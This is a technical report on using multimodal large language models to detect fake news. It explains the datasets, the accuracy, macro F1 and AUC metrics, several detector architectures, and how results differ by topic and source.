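# Multimodal large language models as fake-news detectors: how accuracy, macro F1 and AUC vary by topic and source

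## The task, the main datasets and the three scores

Multimodal fake-news detection automatically sorts news posts, each with a text and an image, into real and fake. Either part can be false. A post can also mislead when both parts are genuine, if a real photograph appears with a true text about something else (an out-of-context pair). Detection is automated because of the volume of fake news. Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, counted 76,107 fake items in 2020, according to the annual report that Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021) cite in *MDFEND*.

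Earlier detectors were fairly small neural networks trained only to detect fake news. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the more recent move to multimodal language models, which are large language models that take images as well as text. A user can ask such a model whether a post is true, or train it further on labelled posts. Trained versions do very well on some datasets and noticeably worse on others. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection* (Li and Yu, 2026) describes a detector that labels 96.9% of test posts correctly on one Chinese dataset and 81.1% on an English one. Within the English dataset, its scores range from 0.734 on one topic to 0.861 on another. Readers need to know who decided which posts were fake and what the scores measure to interpret these figures.

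### What goes in and what comes out

*Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents a post as a pair x = (T, V), a text and an image. Each post has a label y, which is 1 if the post is fake and 0 if it is real, and belongs to one of K topics, such as health or politics. A detector maps the pair to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the post is fake. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns that number into a verdict.

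Papers differ on whether the detector also receives the topic. Li and Yu include it in the input. Feng and colleagues use it in training and have the detector infer it afterwards if nobody supplies it. Their detector's accuracy on the Weibo21 dataset was 91.6% with the correct topic, 90.6% with an inferred topic and 89.3% with a random one, so the correct label helped by only a point or two.

A post also has a source, meaning the platform, publisher or dataset it came from, which this notation leaves out. Each source has its own style and its own share of fakes. Most papers call the topic a "domain", and some use the same word for the source. *FineFake* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both. *Memory-Guided Multi-View Multi-Domain Fake News Detection* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) includes tests on an English collection with three "domains", of which two are fact-checking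 outlets (GossipCop and PolitiFact) and the third is a topic (COVID). A claim that a detector "generalises across domains" can therefore refer to topics or to sources.

A multimodal language model joins an image encoder to a language model. In Li and Yu's detector, the encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connecting module uses 32 learned queries to condense these vectors, and another layer converts the results to the same length as the vectors that represent words. The language model then processes picture and text as one sequence. It would normally continue that sequence with more words, but Li and Yu instead pass the vector at the last position to a small classifier, which outputs the probability that the post is fake. Ai and colleagues give BLIP-2, LLaVA and GPT-4V as examples of multimodal language models. Their list also includes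 CLIP, which measures how well a text and an image match but does not generate text. Task-specific networks often use CLIP as a component, as Lu, Tong and Ye (2025) do in *DAMMFND*, but this report does not count them as multimodal language models on that basis.

### Weibo, Weibo21 and FineFake

Most of the published results by topic come from three datasets. Huang (2026) notes in *SPECTRA* that anyone who wants to recheck those results needs permission from the datasets' creators.

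Weibo21 has the best-documented topic labels. Nan and colleagues collected it from posts dated December 2014 to March 2021. Weibo's Community Management Center had judged the 4,488 fake posts to be misinformation, and NewsVerify, a service that finds and checks suspicious items on Weibo, had verified the 4,640 real ones. The near-even split comes from this way of collecting, so it does not measure how common fake posts are on Weibo. Ten experts each labelled every post by topic independently. A topic stood if more than eight agreed, and the experts settled the remaining posts by discussion. The nine topics are science, military, education, disasters, politics, health, finance, entertainment and society. Nan and colleagues also collected the pictures, but MDFEND, the detector they published with the dataset, uses only the text.

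The older Weibo dataset has 9,528 posts, split almost evenly between real and fake. According to the dataset record by Li (2024), *Weibo and Twitter*, the real posts come from authoritative Chinese sources and the fake ones from Weibo's official rumour-suppression system. Because of this difference, a detector could learn to recognise where a post came from instead of whether it is true. The dataset originally had no topic labels. Lu and colleagues write that they sorted it into nine topics, the same as Weibo21's except that "international" replaces disasters. Their description of the dataset gives no figure for agreement between annotators, so the topic labels deserve less trust than Weibo21's.

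FineFake is in English and much more varied. Zhou and colleagues started from Snopes, an American fact-checking website, and followed the links in its articles to collect 16,909 posts from eight platforms: Snopes itself, Twitter, Reddit, AP News, CNN, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the CDC, the US public-health agency. Five annotators labelled every post, using Snopes as their reference, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They also recorded whether each fake was due to false text, a false image, a mismatch between text and image, a conflict with outside knowledge, or something else. Six topics (politics, entertainment, business, health, society and conflict) cover 16,796 posts, and the other 113 presumably form the "uncategorized" group that Li and Yu mention.

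The table shows the number of fake posts out of all posts for the three topics most important to the rest of this report. The Weibo column uses Feng and colleagues' count, which covers 7,723 of the posts. The other columns use the original counts by Nan and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues.

| Topic | Weibo | Weibo21 | FineFake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 91 of 230 (40%) | 93 of 236 (39%) | no such topic |
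| Health | 519 of 705 (74%) | 515 of 1,000 (52%) | 272 of 710 (38%) |
| Entertainment | 508 of 1,628 (31%) | 440 of 1,440 (31%) | 1,185 of 3,699 (32%) |
| All posts | 4,108 of 7,723 (53%) | 4,488 of 9,128 (49%) | 6,402 of 16,909 (38%) |

The share of fake posts about entertainment is nearly the same across the datasets, but a health post is about twice as likely to be fake in Weibo as in FineFake. The share varies even more by type of platform within FineFake, where 5% of posts from official news sites are fake, compared with 22% of those from social media and 67% of those from Snopes. Such differences in the share of fakes, called label shift, are one reason a detector trained on one source can fail on another.

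Weibo21 has only 236 science posts. Zhu and colleagues hold out a fifth of the dataset for testing, so the test set has about 47 science posts, of which 18 or 19 are fake. One extra mistake lowers accuracy on science by about two points, so a two-point gap between two detectors in a single run may come from one post.

Different papers also use different versions of the same dataset. Feng and colleagues count 9,074 posts in Weibo21, with 1,447 in entertainment and 775 in disasters, against 1,440 and 776 in the original. The total number of real posts is unchanged, but entertainment has seven more real posts and military, politics and disasters together have seven fewer, so a few seem to have been moved between categories. The society category also has 54 fewer fake posts. FineFake changed much more. After dropping what they call corrupted instances, Feng and colleagues keep 5,259 of its 16,909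 posts, and the share that is fake rises from 38% to 57%. Their FineFake scores therefore come from a different mixture of posts than those of Li and Yu, who follow the original split.

### Topics with the same name

Two datasets may use the same topic name for very different posts. FineFake's topics are groups of Snopes tags, and some of the groupings are surprising. Zhou and colleagues put "Science" under society, together with climate change, technology, food, weddings and "Old Wives' Tales". Society also includes the tag for Hurricane Katrina, whereas Weibo21 has a separate topic for disasters. Immigration and law enforcement are under business. Entertainment includes sports, travel, Disney and the paranormal, so it is much broader than celebrity news. Health is the most coherent group, with three tags: health, medical and abortion.

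As a result, there is no English figure for science to compare with the Chinese ones. FineFake's society score includes science posts, but the topic labels alone are not enough to separate their contribution.

Posts from outside Snopes take their topic from the Snopes item that led to them. If a Snopes fact-check about health links to a CNN article, that article counts as health, whatever it is mainly about.

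Results tables can hide differences between the datasets' topic categories. Li and Yu report all three datasets in one table with shared columns and two rows of headings. FineFake's results for conflict posts appear in the military column, and its results for uncategorised posts appear in the education column, so a reader who follows only one row of headings can misread them.

Topics also overlap within a single dataset. Lu and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell Weibo21's topics apart, and their plot of the results showed considerable overlap. They give the example of news about a technical innovation, which can belong equally to technology and economics. Zhu and colleagues also object to single topic labels and built their detector to infer additional topics for each post. I expect this overlap to blur differences between similar topics more than between distant ones such as health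 and entertainment.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

All the scores that depend on verdicts are calculated from four counts, with "fake" as the positive class. TP (true positives) is the number of fake posts labelled fake, FN (false negatives) is the number of fake posts labelled real, FP (false positives) is the number of real posts labelled fake, and TN (true negatives) is the number of real posts labelled real.

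```
accuracy  = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
          = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
macro F1  = (F1 on fake posts + F1 on real posts) / 2
```

Accuracy is the share of posts labelled correctly. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of fake posts that the detector labels as fake. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low. F1 for real posts uses the same formula, with "real" as the positive class. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, so both classes have equal weight however many posts each contains.

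Weibo21's disaster posts show how far these scores can come apart. By Feng and colleagues' count, 591 of the 775 are fake. Suppose a detector answers "fake" every time, without looking at anything. It gets all 591 fakes right and all 184 real posts wrong:

- Accuracy is 591/775 = 0.763.
- F1 on fake posts is 2 × 591 / (2 × 591 + 184) = 0.865.
- F1 on real posts is 0, since it never labels a real post correctly.
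- Macro F1 is (0.865 + 0) / 2 = 0.433.

(With the original count of 776 posts, accuracy is 0.762 and macro F1 is 0.432.)

Now consider a detector that correctly labels about three quarters of each class, say 443 of the 591 fake posts and 138 of the 184 real ones. Its macro F1 is 0.704. Its accuracy is 581/775, or 0.750, which is slightly lower than that of the detector that labels every post fake, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that can't distinguish fake posts from real ones.

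Accuracy on one topic is not directly comparable with accuracy on another, because the mix of real and fake posts differs. In Weibo21, a detector that always gives the more common label has an accuracy of 0.515 on health, 0.606 on science and 0.694 on entertainment. On FineFake's official news sites, labelling everything real gives an accuracy of 0.951. Macro F1 removes most of this problem, because a detector that always gives the same label cannot score above 0.5, whatever the mix. But when one class is small, its F1 is noisy because it is based on few posts, and it still makes up half of the macro F1.

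### AUC

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the detector's probabilities and ignores the cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake post gets a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen real one, with a tie counting as half:

```
AUC = (pairs in which the fake post scores higher + ½ × tied pairs)
      / (number of fake posts × number of real posts)
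```

AUC can be calculated by hand for five posts. Suppose three fake posts have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real posts have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each fake post with each real post gives six pairs.

| Fake post | Against the real post at 0.7 | Against the real post at 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | higher | higher |
| 0.6 | lower | higher |
| 0.4 | lower | higher |

The fake post scores higher in four of the six pairs, so AUC is 4/6 = 0.667. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector classifies three of the five posts correctly, an accuracy of 0.6. Halving all five scores keeps the posts in the same order, so AUC stays at 0.667. But every score is now below 0.5, so the detector labels every post real and accuracy drops to 0.4. A detector can therefore rank posts reasonably well and still misclassify many of them because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

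The detector that labels every disaster post fake gives every post the same score. Every pair of one fake and one real post is therefore tied, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

AUC needs a score for each post, which Li and Yu's classifier produces but a prompted model that replies only "fake" or "real" does not. If the two replies are coded as 1 and 0, the AUC is just the average of recall on fake posts and recall on real posts. It doesn't measure how the model would rank two posts to which it gave the same answer. To get a finer score, an experimenter can compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the words "fake" and "real" before it answered, but hosted models do not always give access to these. Another way is to ask the model for a confidence between 0 and 100. A model that gives most posts the same few round numbers produces many ties, though, so an AUC from stated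 confidence is a rougher measurement than one from a trained classifier.

### Which F1 a paper means

Many papers in this field report "F1" without saying which kind. Lu and Li (2026), in *From Blind Transfer to Wise Selection*, list their scores as accuracy, F1-score and AUC, and Li and Yu do much the same. One likely reason is that the choice makes little difference on a whole dataset with about as many fake posts as real ones. Li and Yu, for example, report 0.914 for both the F1 and the accuracy of MDFEND on Weibo21.

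The F1 scores reported for MDFEND are macro F1. Nan and colleagues label their results only "f1-score", but Zhu and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, state that they report macro F1, and their figures for MDFEND on the same dataset match the originals to four decimal places: 0.9137 overall, 0.9400 on health and 0.9066 on entertainment. Li and Yu's own figures for MDFEND on Weibo21 are within 0.003 of these on every topic, so their topic columns are very likely macro F1 too.

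Lu and colleagues and Li and Yu both report scores labelled only "F1" for MMDFND, a task-specific network from 2024 that later papers often use for comparison. On FineFake, Li and Yu give it an accuracy of 0.789 and an F1 of 0.786. If 38% of the test posts are fake, as in the full dataset, then at that accuracy F1 on fake posts can be at most 0.782, even if the network catches every fake, and F1 on real posts must be at least 0.795. The reported 0.786 lies between these limits, so it would have to be an average over both classes. The same reasoning applies to Li and Yu's own detector, by a wider margin. It does not show whether the average is macro F1 or weighted F1, which weights each class by its number of posts.

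Zhou and colleagues use weighted F1 when they test on an unfamiliar topic or platform, because the share of fakes differs so much between platforms. They use macro F1 when they sort fakes by the reason they are fake, and an unspecified F1 when they classify items as real or fake. Weighting by class size raises the score of a detector that leans towards the larger class. The detector that calls every disaster post fake has an F1 of 0.865 on fake posts, a weighted F1 of 0.660 and a macro F1 of 0.433.

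## How a multimodal language model is made into a detector

A multimodal language model normally continues text, so developers have to adapt it before it gives a usable verdict on a post. Ai and colleagues sort the methods partly by whether they change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. Developers can leave the weights alone and rely on the prompt or a small added classifier, or they can adjust the weights by training the model on labelled posts. Ai and colleagues have a separate group for systems that split the work into steps, such as finding evidence and then looking for contradictions. Detectors often combine these methods.

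### Asking for a label

The simplest method is to give the model a post and ask whether it is fake. This method, called zero-shot use, needs no labelled posts, but the model answers in text, which may not contain a verdict.

Qi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *SNIFFER*, tried such a prompt on three open models. It contained a caption, a picture and an explanation that rumourmongers reuse pictures from other events. The model had to reply with one of two fixed sentences, either a "Yes" if the picture was rightly used or a "No" with blanks for the detail that did not match. According to the caption in their example, NASA used the Saturn V booster between 1967 and 1972. InstructBLIP repeated the dates and gave no verdict. LLaVA-Adapter-V2 answered "No", wrongly claiming that the caption referred to Apollo 11 and that Apollo 11 had not used a Saturn V. Woodpecker also answered "No", after wrongly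 dating the launch in the picture to the 1980s.

Current models follow an answer format much more reliably than these early ones, but they can still give a made-up reason for a well-formatted verdict. An experimenter also has to decide what to do with replies that contain no verdict. Counting them as errors gives a lower accuracy than dropping them.

### Adding a classification layer

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on labelled examples. A developer can keep the model's usual output and train it to write the right answer, or can replace that output with a classification layer. The layer takes one vector h that represents the whole post and turns it into a probability:

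```
z = w · h + b
ŷ = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so z = 0 gives 0.5 and z = 1.4 gives 0.80. Training lowers the binary cross-entropy loss, averaged over the labelled posts:

```
loss = −[ y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) ]
```

For a fake post (y = 1), the loss is 0.22 if the predicted probability is 0.8 and 1.20 if it is 0.3. To reduce this loss, training adjusts w, b and any of the model's own weights that the developer has left adjustable.

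Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, and Ai and colleagues list several methods that need less. One, low-rank adaptation, leaves a large matrix of weights W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, two thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

A classification layer always produces a score, so there are no unusable replies, but it doesn't explain the score. Training also favors any feature that separates fake from real posts in the training set, including wording or picture style unrelated to whether a post is true.

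### RAMM, from a post to a probability

Li, Yu and colleagues call their detector RAMM, for "retrieval-augmented multimodal model". Suppose it receives a health post that says doctors have confirmed that warm salt water dissolves gallstones within a week, alongside an ultrasound scan of a gallbladder. The claim is false, so its label is y = 1.

RAMM processes the picture I first:

```
V = MLP( Q-Former( ViT(I) ) ) = {v₁, …, v₃₂}
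```

ViT is a vision transformer that cuts the picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, so a 224 × 224 pixel scan gives 16 × 16 = 256 squares. It computes a vector for each square that also reflects what is in the others. The Q-Former then condenses these vectors using 32 learned queries, which are the same for every picture. For each query, it takes a weighted average of the vectors, giving the most weight to those that match the query best. One query might mostly pick up the dark outline of the gallbladder and another the lettering at the edge of the scan, although nobody assigns these roles. Fine lettering may be lost at this stage. The MLP, a small neural network, then converts the 32 results into vectors of the same length as word vectors.

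The text goes through the language model's own tokenizer, which splits it into words and pieces of words, and each piece has its own vector. If the gallstone text has 40 pieces, the language model receives 72 vectors, with the picture first:

```
E = {v₁, …, v₃₂, a₁, …, a₄₀}
h = LLM(E)[−1]
```

The index −1 means the last position. In this kind of language model, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last vector can reflect the whole post. RAMM's language model is Qwen2.5-7B for the Chinese datasets and Llama3-8B for the English one.

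A classification layer on h would already make an ordinary fine-tuned detector. RAMM adds two ways of using other posts.

### A similar post as a worked example

RAMM first looks for the training post that most resembles the new one. CLIP encodes both pictures and both texts, and RAMM compares picture with picture and text with text by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. It picks the training post with the highest average. With invented similarities, the search for the gallstone post might look like this:

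| Training post | Picture | Text | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake: olive oil flushes out gallstones overnight, with a scan | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Real: a hospital explains gallstone surgery, with a scan | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Fake: salt water cures tonsillitis, with a photo of a glass | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The olive-oil post wins. RAMM puts it and the new post into one template, with the visual vectors of each picture in the right place, and the language model processes them together. The last vector of this longer sequence, h_pre, goes to the classification layer:

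```
ŷ = σ( Linear(h_pre) )
```

Li, Yu and colleagues describe this as reasoning by analogy with a known case. Their formulas don't specify whether the template includes the known post's label, which greatly affects how useful the analogy can be. If the olive-oil post comes with the label "fake", it is direct evidence about a similar claim. Without the label, the model can only compare the posts and rely on what it learned about such posts in training. A label could also mislead the model, because with slightly different similarities the hospital's real post would have been the example. The step seems to help overall, since removing it lowered F1 by 2.1 to 2.4 points on the three datasets.

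### Posts with the same narrative

Fake posts often come in clusters that promote the same story with different words and pictures. A search by surface similarity can miss the connection, so the team uses a larger model, Qwen3-MAX, to summarize the central claim of each post in one neutral sentence. In the prompt, they instruct the model not to judge whether the claim is true and give two examples, a post about a poll worker shredding ballots and one about a suspicious jump in a vote graph, both summarized as "Election fraud has been proven beyond doubt."

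For the gallstone post, the sentence might be "A cheap home remedy makes medical treatment unnecessary." A text-embedding model turns the sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. RAMM then finds the three posts on the same topic and the two posts on other topics whose narratives are closest to this one. The three health posts might promote olive oil for gallstones, vinegar for kidney stones and herbal tea for cataracts. The other two might be a science post about running cars on tap water and a society post about a kitchen powder that replaces plumbers. In tests of different numbers of matches on Weibo, three from the same topic and two from other topics worked best.

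RAMM combines the five matches into one comparison vector:

```
h⁺ = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + p₄h₄ + p₅h₅
```

Each h here is the language model's vector for one of the matched posts. A small trained network sets the weights p, which are positive and add up to 1, according to how well each narrative fits the new post. Another network takes h and h⁺ and predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. A random draw from this distribution gives Z, a compact vector meant to hold the narrative that h and h⁺ share.

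Three extra losses shape Z during training. The alignment loss is low when Z is closer to its own h⁺ than to the comparison vectors of other posts. The reconstruction loss is low when a decoder can recover h from Z, so that details of the individual post survive. The compression loss penalises distributions far from a standard normal one, which discourages Z from carrying unnecessary detail. The complete loss is

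```
L = L_class + 0.2 L_align + 0.1 L_recon + 0.2 L_compress
```

where L_class is the cross-entropy loss from the classification layer.

When RAMM classifies a new post, the worked example is part of its input. Li, Yu and colleagues write that RAMM also retrieves narrative matches at this stage, but the formula for ŷ has no term for them, so they seem to influence the result through the weights adjusted during training.

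RAMM chooses matches by narrative and topic, regardless of whether they are true. A fake post claiming that salt water dissolves gallstones could therefore be matched with a hospital's post explaining that it does *not*, since embedding models often place a claim and its denial close together. Alignment could then make the representations of the two posts more alike. The paper's theoretical appendix addresses a general version of this problem by dividing the information in a post into a part C that it shares with its matches and a part U of its own. It argues that alignment alone discards U even when U helps to predict the label. The reconstruction loss is meant to preserve U. In the gallstone case, U may be only the word "not", and the argument does not guarantee that so small a difference survives.

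### SNIFFER and pictures out of context

SNIFFER is a fine-tuned version of InstructBLIP that still answers in words. It judges whether a genuine picture belongs with its caption, which is a narrower question than whether a post is true. InstructBLIP has the same main parts as RAMM, and Qi and colleagues train only the Q-Former, leaving the image encoder and the 13-billion-parameter language model unchanged. They first train it on news captions, because InstructBLIP used a person's name in only 27% of its descriptions of people and otherwise wrote words like "man" or "woman". They then train it on mismatched pairs with explanations. GPT-4 wrote these explanations without access to the pictures, by comparing the false caption with the picture's original caption and a short machine-written description. To judge a new pair, SNIFFER checks the picture against the caption (the internal check),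 using a Google tool that names people and objects. It also checks the caption against text from web pages where the picture has appeared (the external check). The language model then combines the two results into a verdict and an explanation. The chatbot in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a study in three countries, uses the same two checks.

The gallstone post would be a hard case for the internal check, because a gallbladder scan fits a text about gallstones. The external check could cast doubt on the post if the scan had first appeared with a different story.

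### Checking the language model's reasons

*Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes MMRGV, a system in which a language model analyses each post and smaller trained models use its analyses to classify the post. The language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, analyses each post three times: the text alone, the fit between text and picture, and the picture alone. The prompt includes four examples. Each analysis, or rationale, comes with a judgement of "real", "fake" or "undetermined".

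Trained models then estimate how far to trust each rationale. RoBERTa, a text encoder, turns the post's text and the rationales into vectors, and Swin Transformer does the same for the picture. An attention step combines each rationale with the part of the post it discusses. From the result X′, one small network predicts whether the language model's judgement was correct, and another computes a gate g between 0 and 1 that scales the rationale's vector R′:

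```
g = σ( MLP(X′) )
r′ = g × average(R′)
```

The gate and the estimated probability that the judgement is correct come from two networks with separate weights, so the two values can differ. Both networks take X′ as input, and training on the correctness question helps to shape X′. A final classifier receives the vector for the text and the three scaled rationales.

During training, the step that Chen and colleagues call "verification" counts a rationale as correct if its judgement matches the post's label, and as incorrect if the judgement is wrong or undetermined. No part of the step looks up facts. For the gallstone post, the second rationale might be that the scan matches the text, so the post is real. This would count as incorrect because the post is fake, even though the scan does match the text. A rationale that relied on an invented fact to reach "fake" would count as correct. The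 trained models can therefore learn when a matching picture is poor evidence that a post is real, but they do not learn whether the statements in a rationale are accurate.

On Weibo, MMRGV correctly classified more than 90% of the posts that the language model had misjudged from a given perspective. These corrections must draw on patterns in the labelled posts as well as on the language model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that writing several rationales for each verdict takes more computation, and that three fixed perspectives may not suit every topic.

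### Turning the picture into text

*UNITE-FND* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025) uses a multimodal language model only to describe the picture. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes the description, a program adds it to the post's title, and a small text-only model classifies the post. Mukherjee and Ghosh wrote six prompts and used each to make a separate version of their 55,000-post dataset. One prompt asks for a list of objects, and two ask for short descriptions that combine visible facts with some interpretation. Another asks for spatial relations, such as who is facing whom. The last two ask for signs of manipulation, such as inconsistent lighting, and one of these also asks the model to map the objects in the scene.

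The classifiers range from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to a version of DeBERTa with about 400 million, so they run on an ordinary laptop. But every new picture still needs a call to Gemini, and the classifier cannot recover anything the description leaves out. For example, an object list for the gallstone post might be "ultrasound scan, label, measurement marks", which would not help identify where the image came from, even if a hospital's name was printed on the scan.

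Mukherjee and Ghosh propose a score for how much of a picture survives in its description. They project the picture's features and the text's features into a common space and calculate

```
s = (cosine similarity + 1) / 2
preservation = 1 − e^(−5s)
```

All six prompts score 0.9175 or 0.9176, about the same as two unrelated vectors, whose cosine similarity of about 0 gives s = 0.5 and a score of 0.918. The projections use randomly initialised weights, which would explain the match. The paper presents these scores as strong preservation, but they are no evidence that the descriptions keep the important information. The classifier's accuracy is a better test, although a classifier can also do well from the title alone.

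### Task-specific networks

The older approach has no large language model at its core. A task-specific network has separate encoders for text and picture, several small subnetworks called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes. Nan and colleagues give a simple version in MDFEND, their text-only detector:

```
a = softmax( G(e_topic ⊕ e_text) )
v = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + a_T r_T
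```

Here e_topic is a learned vector for the topic, e_text is a vector for the post, and ⊕ joins them end to end. G is a small network, and softmax turns its output into positive weights that add up to 1. Each r is the output of one expert, and v is the combined vector that goes to the classifier. The gallstone post might get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three experts if it is labelled health, and quite different weights if it is labelled science. Training determines what each expert specialises in.

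MMDFND applies the idea to posts with pictures. It arranges its experts in successive layers, with some experts for patterns common to all topics and others for patterns specific to one. A later step adjusts the balance between the two kinds of information. MMDFND also uses the similarity of text and picture as a weight, but only after merging them. Feng and colleagues argue that this is too late because conflicting signals have already mixed. They replaced the picture in a health post with an unrelated political one. MMDFND's probability of "fake" was 0.495, almost exactly at the cut-off, while their own network, which uses the similarity before merging, gave 0.762. This is one constructed example, and Feng and colleagues note that honest news often has loosely related stock photos.

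DAMMFND, by Lu and colleagues, infers topic information from the post itself. It encodes the text with BERT, the picture with a masked autoencoder (a network trained to fill in missing parts of pictures), and the two together with CLIP. Each of these three views has 18 parallel extractors, with a gate to weight them. DAMMFND multiplies the combined view by the similarity between text and picture, so a mismatch weakens that view.

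It then splits each view into two branches, one for topic and one for meaning. Training pushes the topic branch to predict the post's topic and the meaning branch to make all nine Weibo21 topics look equally likely. This is meant to reduce negative transfer, where training on one topic makes a detector worse on another. Weibo21 has over 11 times as many society posts as science posts, so weights shared by all topics may suit society posts at the expense of science posts. With separate branches, the network can share what is common across topics while keeping topic-specific cues apart. Another gate controls how much topic information to add back for each view's prediction.

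The last step weights the three predictions:

```
ŷ = w_text ŷ_text + w_image ŷ_image + w_both ŷ_both
```

The weights depend on the topic features and add up to 1. Suppose the three predictions for the gallstone post are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which favour the text, give 0.77. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which favour the picture, give 0.61. Lu and colleagues expect pictures to matter more in entertainment and text to matter more in politics and economics. (Their published formula also divides the sum by three. If the three predictions are probabilities, that would keep ŷ at or below one third and no post could pass a cut-off of 0.5, so the division is probably a slip or the code differs.)

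### What information each design can use

The designs differ in what they bring to a claim that was not in their training posts.

| Design | General knowledge | Labelled training data | Looked up for each post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model | The whole language model | None | Nothing, unless it has web search |
| RAMM | A language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Real and fake posts | Similar posts from the training set |
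| SNIFFER | A language model with 13 billion parameters | Matched and mismatched picture-caption pairs | Names of people and things in the picture, and web pages that contain it |
| MMRGV | A language model with 72 billion parameters, through its rationales | Real and fake posts | Nothing |
| UNITE-FND | Gemini 1.5 Pro, through its picture descriptions | Real and fake posts | Nothing |
| MMDFND and DAMMFND | Pre-trained text and image encoders | Real and fake posts | Nothing |

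A language model with billions of parameters has probably learned enough from medical text to contradict the claim about gallstones. DAMMFND's encoders also learned from large amounts of text and images, but they are much smaller and were not trained to answer questions. This difference is the main reason to expect a language model to do better on unfamiliar topics. However, a fine-tuned detector may not use what the language model knows. If "doctors have confirmed" appears mostly in fake training posts, the classification layer can correctly label the gallstone post as fake from that phrase alone, and it would also label a real medical announcement with the same wording as fake.

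Recent events are harder to check. If a hospital burned down yesterday, neither the language model's original training nor the labelled posts can contain that fact. RAMM's retrieval does not solve this, because it searches only the training set and can at best find an older story about a hospital fire. SNIFFER's web pages can be newer, but fewer than 60% of the pairs in Qi and colleagues' experiments had any retrieved evidence. Using only the retrieved text, SNIFFER caught 92.9% of mismatched pairs but accepted only 76.0% of genuine ones, partly because the search often found no relevant page to support genuine news.

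## Trained detectors on familiar sources: results by topic

A familiar-source test evaluates a detector on posts from the same dataset as its training posts. This is the easiest setting for a trained detector, and most published results by topic come from it. RAMM, which compares each new post with similar ones from its training set, has the highest overall scores in the comparison by Li, Yu and colleagues. The topic scores in the table are F1, very likely macro F1.

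| Dataset | Science | Health | Entertainment | Overall F1 | Overall accuracy | Overall AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibo | 0.935 | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Weibo21 | 0.962 | 0.979 | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.969 | 0.991 |
| FineFake | no such topic | 0.793 | 0.861 | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.892 |

The dataset matters much more than the topic here. RAMM mislabels 3.1% of posts on Weibo21 and 18.9% on FineFake, about six times the rate. A detector that called every FineFake post real would be right about 62% of the time. RAMM's AUC is also lower on FineFake, where it gives a random fake post a higher fakeness score than a random real one 89 times in 100, compared with 99 times in 100 on Weibo21. Moving the cut-off for calling a post fake would therefore probably leave most of the FineFake errors in place.

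RAMM's use of different language models for English and Chinese can't be the main reason for the gap, because other detectors also do worse on FineFake than on Weibo21. The task-specific network DAMMFND drops from 0.947 accuracy on Weibo21 to 0.794 on FineFake, and the text-only MDFEND drops from 0.914 to 0.788.

Within FineFake, the clearest topic difference is between conflict and entertainment. All seven detectors with topic scores do worse on conflict, by 9 to 13 points of F1. With 1,718 conflict posts and 3,699 entertainment posts, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The detectors also do worse on health than on entertainment, by 4 to 7 points. However, all seven were tested on the same posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be.

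### Other detectors built on language models

Li, Yu and colleagues compare RAMM with four other detectors that they class as multimodal language model methods, but report only their overall scores on Weibo and FineFake. BLIP-2 is a general multimodal model. SNIFFER was designed for out-of-context pairs. GSFND uses a language model to write extra fake news in three styles for the training set, and NRFE learns from pairs of news items and correct or incorrect reasoning about them. The last three rows show networks without a large language model.

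| Detector | Weibo accuracy | FineFake accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 | 0.872 | 0.757 |
| SNIFFER | 0.903 | 0.781 |
| GSFND | 0.938 | 0.785 |
| NRFE | 0.945 | 0.799 |
| RAMM | 0.961 | 0.811 |
| MDFEND (text only) | 0.903 | 0.788 |
| MMDFND | 0.933 | 0.789 |
| DAMMFND | 0.944 | 0.794 |

Fine-tuned BLIP-2 does worse than MDFEND on both datasets, even though MDFEND is older, much smaller and uses only text. On FineFake, SNIFFER and GSFND also score slightly below MDFEND. NRFE is about level with DAMMFND on Weibo and half a point ahead on FineFake. So a large language model does not by itself give a detector an advantage on familiar sources. Li, Yu and colleagues describe each comparison model in about a sentence and don't give its training settings, so some of the weaker results may be due to how they trained the models.

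RAMM's own advantage seems to depend on its additions to the language model. Li, Yu and colleagues removed or simplified one part at a time and measured F1 on all three datasets. Besides the worked example, whose removal cost 2.1 to 2.4 points, they tested the way RAMM finds posts with the same narrative:

- Retrieving matches only from the same topic cost 1.2 to 1.8 points.
- Choosing matches by the similarity of their pictures and texts, instead of by narrative, cost 1.6 to 2.2 points.
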